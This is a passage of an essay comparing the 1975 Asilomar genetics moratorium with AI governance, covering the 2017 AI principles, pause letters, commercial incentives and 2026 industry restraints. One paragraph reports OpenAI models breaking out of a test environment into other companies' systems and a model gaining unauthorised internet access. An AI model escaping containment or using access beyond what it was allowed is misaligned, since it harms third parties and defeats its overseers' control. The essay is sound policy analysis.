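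Writing something more like the Berg letter would have been harder for the 2017 participants than it was for the biologists. The biologists knew which enzyme made the experiments easy and which viruses caused tumours, while in 2017 nobody could have drawn up a comparable list for AI with much confidence. AI researchers also didn't belong to a single profession that the principles could address. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who also signed, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that AI was a "Frankenstein-stitching together of various communities", with no licences or required training, and that this would make a professional code very hard to impose. He considered principles "much better than nothing" but a poor primary defence.

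Even so, the participants could have agreed on a few actions, such as publishing the results of named safety tests before releasing a system. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* says that, compared with the 1975 conference, the 2017 meeting "only has principles", and that the field still needs industry-wide agreement on which research is hazardous and how to limit it.

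The Future of Life Institute can fairly reply that it never claimed to have written rules. In its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals".

### Influence on legislators and later frameworks

The principles did fairly well by that more modest standard. California's legislature endorsed them in a resolution in 2018, and a legislator introduced a second resolution in 2023, though neither placed a duty on any developer. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), the text of the second resolution in the AI legislation database AGORA, reproduces all 23 principles and would have the legislature support them as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. It orders only that a clerk send out copies. AGORA marks it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but that was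 the last day of the session and may simply be when the bill's file closed.

The principles were also among the first of many public statements on AI ethics. Blue and Hogan (2024), two of their sharpest critics, accept in *Getting democracy wrong* that the principles helped set the agenda for later frameworks, citing a 2020 survey of AI principles from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. It is hard to say how much of the agreement among later frameworks came from Asilomar, because later writers could have drawn directly on earlier efforts by Stanford, the White House and the engineering association IEEE. Lin valued the list for consolidating those efforts.

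### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter began by quoting principle 20 from the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar list, that society should plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", and said that this was not happening. The principles therefore gave critics a standard by which to judge the companies, but a company could accept the standard, insist that its own care was commensurate and keep training.

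The proposed pause was much easier to check than anything in the 2017 text because it specified an activity, a threshold and a minimum length, although someone would have had to define "more powerful". By the Future of Life Institute's count, 31,810 people signed the proposal, more than five times as many as signed the principles, but no company paused.

Clear wording was evidently not enough. In 1974 Boyer and Cohen signed a request to defer experiments that they were better placed than almost anyone to do. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute lists Bengio, Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the author Yuval Noah Harari among the prominent signatories of the pause letter, and none of them ran a laboratory about to overtake GPT-4. Kahn (2023) reports in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that one head of an AI company, Emad Mostaque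 of Stability AI, did sign at the start. Within months, Musk launched his own AI company, xAI (Fortune, 2023).

Altman, whose company had the most to lose, did not sign the letter. He said it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The criticism has some merit, because Berg's committee had specified which experiments to halt. But two months later Altman signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not require him to stop anything, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that it hardly offered more nuance.

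Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, later told *MIT Technology Review* that the letter was partly meant to make public conversation about existential risk possible, as Blue and Hogan relate. It may well have succeeded in that, since company leaders were talking openly about extinction by May. However, he gave the interview six months after the letter, when everyone knew that the companies had ignored it, so his account is weak evidence of what the signatories had hoped for in March.

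In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. By the institute's count, 134,015 people have signed the call. Futurism's *Steves Unite* lists Altman, Amodei and Musk among the notable people who did not sign.

### Who the principles served

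Besides objecting to vagueness, Blue and Hogan argue that the institute used the prestige of the 1975 meeting to promote longtermism, keep the public out of the debate and strengthen industry's hold on AI governance. Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the distant future, especially from catastrophe, should be a priority today. Blue and Hogan think it draws attention away from harms that automated systems already cause, such as surveillance, racial discrimination and worse conditions for workers, and from the companies that profit.

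The programme only partly supports this. Superintelligence took up one of the five main sessions and human-level AI another, but economics and law had a session each. Most of the principles do not concern the distant future, and several cover privacy, liberty and the sharing of wealth. Blue and Hogan therefore exaggerate when they say that the conference focused on existential risks and "doomsday speculations". Weld's account is better evidence for their view. He attended and signed the principles, but still felt that the meeting had neglected nearer-term risks, including the difficulty of explaining what machine-learning systems have learned.

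Their broader case against longtermism, including the claim that it has roots in eugenics, comes from other critics of the movement, not from the 23 principles. Blue and Hogan see the principles' concern with catastrophic risk from AI as a distraction, but readers who take that risk seriously will see it as foresight. Some of their criticisms of the text hold up either way. For example, Principle 12 gives people rights over the data they generate but does not mention data that others collect about them. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, found another gap within weeks of the conference. The two transparency principles cover only the causes of harm and decisions in court, which he thought much too narrow for a technology that would alter society so deeply.

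The complaint about public participation is stronger, though Blue and Hogan make some errors. They put attendance at over 1,000, more than six times the number Conn lists. They also name Meredith Whittaker among the critical scholars who were conspicuously absent, but she is in the conference photograph. So is Kate Crawford, another prominent critic of the industry, who spoke on the panel about AI and law. They say human rights organisations were missing too, but Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch sat on the policy panel.

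The meeting was still undemocratic. The institute chose the participants, who then decided on the text. Everyone else could watch the videos, comment and add a signature, but could not change the text. Hurlbut and others had made the same objection to the 1975 conference, but the 2017 organisers had less excuse. The 1975 participants could at least say that laboratory safety was a technical question, whereas those in 2017 were voting on how to share prosperity and whose ideals superintelligence should serve. Expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority on either question.

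Blue and Hogan cite Berg's warning to act before companies dominate a field. Their claim that all the organisers had vested financial interests in AI goes too far. Of the seven members of the scientific organising committee, Conn lists three with posts at Microsoft, Google and IBM, and four with only university positions. Still, industry was far more involved than in 1975, and Musk was both a sponsor and a speaker.

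The institute later asked the companies to stop training their most valuable products and campaigned for a ban on what several of them are trying to build, which counts against the idea that it was acting for the industry. But the principles could serve the companies without anyone intending it. Executives could sign in 2017, gain some credit for responsibility and remain the only judges of whether they had kept their word.

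## Whether AI's commercial setting defeats the precedents

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 mostly worked in universities and relied on public grants. The people who build the most capable AI systems work for competing companies, and few of them can stop a project unless their employer agrees. Some of those who know the Asilomar conference best, including its main organiser, doubt that this kind of agreement can hold where commercial interests are at stake.

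### The case that it is too late

In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg urged publicly funded scientists to agree with the public, as early as possible, on how to regulate a new technology. Once corporate scientists dominate the research, he wrote in a passage that Grace quotes, "it will simply be too late". In 2003, Rees had also seen more reasons for restraint than in 1975, but he thought a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach because there were many more researchers and commercial pressure had made them more competitive.

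Many of the original organisers attended a reunion workshop in 2000. Blue and Hogan report that the participants judged the Asilomar model outdated, partly because commercial interests in genomics had given scientists conflicts of interest that undermined self-governance. Opinion on biotechnology had also polarised, and promises of containment had failed to calm the public about genetically modified food. The participants still wanted to keep the process, but with more kinds of people involved.

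The commercial objection is about incentives. Suppose two AI companies would both rather slow down together than race. A company that slows alone loses customers, investment and perhaps its lead. It also gains by carrying on if its rival slows. Each does better by racing, whether or not the other slows, so both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies to the industry.

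Biologists also competed for discoveries and prizes, but their competitors were the same colleagues who awarded the credit. A biologist who got a result first by breaking the moratorium would have had to publish the experiment, and so reveal the violation, to get credit for it. An AI company gets its rewards from customers and investors, who may never learn that it skipped a precaution and may not object if they do.

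### What biotechnology companies did

The best reply is the example of biotechnology, where many critics expected companies to ignore the NIH guidelines, which did not bind them. But Berg told Grace that industry conformed better than almost any academic centre, and Baltimore told her that companies obeyed every recommendation of NIH's advisory committee.

Companies had good reasons to comply. Their plants and laboratories stood in the middle of towns, and Berg thought that neighbours would have picketed a company and shut it down if they had caught it flouting the rules. Such a company would also have struggled to defend a lawsuit if someone had fallen ill. Compliance was cheap by comparison, since companies could afford to build secure laboratories, while university departments made do with altering old ones. Berg also said that for the first five or ten years, most corporate laboratories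 employed nobody who understood the technique. Some of that perfect record may therefore come from companies that could not yet do the experiments.

Both witnesses helped to organise Asilomar, but they were speaking about forty years later, and documents from the time complicate their account. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that commercial interest preceded the conference. In November 1974, with the moratorium in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the Berg letter. The application broke no rule, but some Stanford scientists worried about how it would look to patent the technique while telling everyone else to go slow. Two of Cohen and Boyer's co-authors refused to sign away their own claims as inventors. One of them, Robert Helling, asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar,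 but Cohen would not discuss it.

Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that companies also sent people to the Asilomar meeting, including Eli Lilly, the main American producer of insulin. So the moratorium survived some commercial ambition, but it never faced a race between companies, because Boyer did not co-found Genentech, his gene-splicing company, until April 1976.

The race to clone the insulin gene came soon afterwards. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, began cloning the rat gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. He apparently thought it was cleared. His laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones for a time before destroying them. The group then published the result with a certified plasmid. NIH had certified that plasmid only three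 weeks before the work was finished, so some people suspected that the paper did not describe the experiment as performed. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

This supports Berg on a narrow reading, because the offender was a university laboratory that could lose federal money. But Genentech's first venture capital was paying for insulin work in Boyer's laboratory at the same university, and Goodman was one of Boyer's competitors. The same competition drove both the breach and the good behaviour, so it makes little sense to count the first as academic and the second as commercial.

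Genentech kept to the rules by changing the experiment. Cloning the human insulin gene from natural DNA required a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind. Boyer did not want to work in one, and he had seen breaches derail other projects, so in February 1977 he hired chemists at the City of Hope hospital to build the gene from scratch. The guidelines dealt mainly with unknown fragments of natural DNA, so they did not block the use of a synthetic gene. By September 1978 Genentech's bacteria were making insulin.

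This served the purpose of the rules, even if one could call it a loophole, because a synthetic gene carries no hidden tumour virus. Yi argues that the race might have ended differently without Asilomar. The episode is the best evidence in the biotechnology record that safety rules and commercial competition can coexist, but it depended on a safer route to the same product. Because AI companies sell capability, they have no equivalent route if the danger comes from capability itself.

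Commercial success may also have weakened the threat of legislation that kept everyone careful. Berg came to believe that Congress lost interest in banning the research because Genentech's founding and first share issue made a ban look like "shooting yourself in the foot". The share issue cannot be the whole explanation, because it came in 1980, more than a year after NIH had begun relaxing its rules. Even so, a government that expects to profit from an industry is less likely to make a convincing threat to legislate against it.

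### The two settings compared

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mainly government; Baltimore put NIH's share of research money at 90% or more | Investors, parent companies and customers |
| Number and size of actors | Many small laboratories and a few scientists whom everyone respected | A handful of very large companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Cost of a pause | Some delayed papers and thesis projects | Delayed products, falling share prices, possible harm to the wider economy |
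| What a rival gains | Credit for a discovery | Customers, capital and perhaps a lasting technical lead |
| Secrecy | Scientists published their methods, though few knew of the patent plans | Companies keep unreleased models and training methods to themselves |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Usually, once the result is in print | Rarely, unless a system causes trouble outside the company or an employee talks |
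| Threat of outside regulation | Strong enough to frighten the participants | Real for the release of models, weak for a general slowdown |

Most of the rows favour the pessimists, but the row on the number of actors does not. Rees was right that research communities have grown, yet very few companies can afford to train the most capable models. Getting those companies to agree in principle has been fairly easy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a deliberate slowdown, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours, according to Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

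Acting on the agreement is harder. Martin, a former US Treasury official, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the leaders spoke. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, a real sacrifice if the delay lasts. But neither company wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. An agreement among American companies also could not bind their Chinese competitors.

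### Who restrained the companies in 2026

Anthropic had the best-known promise to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment, first made in 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

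The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors' progress and safety. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level has contained the risk, it will delay until its own containment matches theirs. Neither promise covers the case people worry about most, a close race against a careless rival, in which Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

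Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* presents the rewrite as part of a wider retreat under competitive pressure. In Anthropic's defence, the old promise was less firm than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at the company writing in a personal capacity, points out that earlier versions already allowed for revision if other developers made no similar commitments. A promise that rivals can trigger might also draw them in, because it gives them something to respond to, which an unconditional promise does not. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it loosened the commitment in anticipation. Its managers proposed the change and its board approved it, and they can still decide whether to apply or revise whatever restraint remains.

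In July, employees of AI companies spoke for themselves in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures by its website's count and over 1,200 by press counts. They warned that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

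Unlike the 2023 pause letter, this statement was signed by people who could halt AI work themselves: Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. But it doesn't ask them to. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories and said that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. The statement also wasn't purely a researchers' initiative, since Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Boyer and Cohen endorsed a halt to their own experiments, whereas the 2026 signatories asked a government to make a halt possible and didn't have to change anything at work in the meantime.

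OpenAI has twice paused some of its work. In July its models broke out of a test environment and into other companies' systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company then suspended parts of its training for two weeks. In August its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, were still on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

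These pauses disprove the claim that no company can ever afford to stop alone. OpenAI's managers stopped valuable work while competing with other companies, and OpenAI still released a new leading model between the two pauses. The managers had a similar motive to the biotechnology companies of the 1970s, because an AI system that breaks into other firms is a legal and commercial problem for its owner. That motive is much weaker when the danger falls on everyone and no single company would be blamed. The managers also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the July episode might have reached the level at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause, but the company did not confirm whether it had.

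Some researchers left instead. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio asked others to leave too, in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*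 (October 2026).

A researcher who resigns restrains only one person's work. When Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, his colleagues finished the bomb. Mass resignations could do more, since companies compete hard for skilled staff, but the people most likely to leave are also the most likely to object from inside. The threat of resignation is also weakening as AI does more of the work. In June Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. An AI company may soon be able to do much of its research without most of its researchers, whereas nobody could have spliced genes in 1974 without the biologists.

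The US government imposed the year's firmest restraints. During the summer, Nolan reports, export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models entirely for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Those measures limited who could use finished models but did not restrict what companies could train. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a general slowdown, saying, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause."

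Later that month companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work without a common standard. The government set the timetable and managers accepted it. Researchers may have helped create the pressure, but they did not write the terms and cannot enforce them.

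### What a new Asilomar would need

Some writers, including Gilad Abiri, still treat Asilomar as a usable model for AI. His *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries make themselves less safe when they drop safety rules to win an AI race. OpenAI's *AI policy window* makes a related proposal, promising to develop voluntary standards with other leading companies "with or without government support". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, urged companies in a comment added to *Pacing the Frontier* to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

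This works only if a company loses more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. That is plausible for precautions such as better security, outside testing and prompt reporting of accidents. They cost little compared with building a leading model, and a company caught without them would face angry customers and lawsuits, much as a careless biotechnology firm would have. Even on these precautions, companies' conduct is mixed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals that would require outside audits. A company that expects to follow a rule anyway has little reason to fight a law that would hold its rivals to it.

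An AI slowdown is far more expensive than the biologists' pause was, and each company would need to know that the others had slowed too. Biologists could read one another's papers, but AI companies would need inspectors, including some equivalent in China, who could see how much computing power a rival was using and what it was training. They would also need a body that could take away something they depend on, as NIH could take away a grant. Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he told Axios. He said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.
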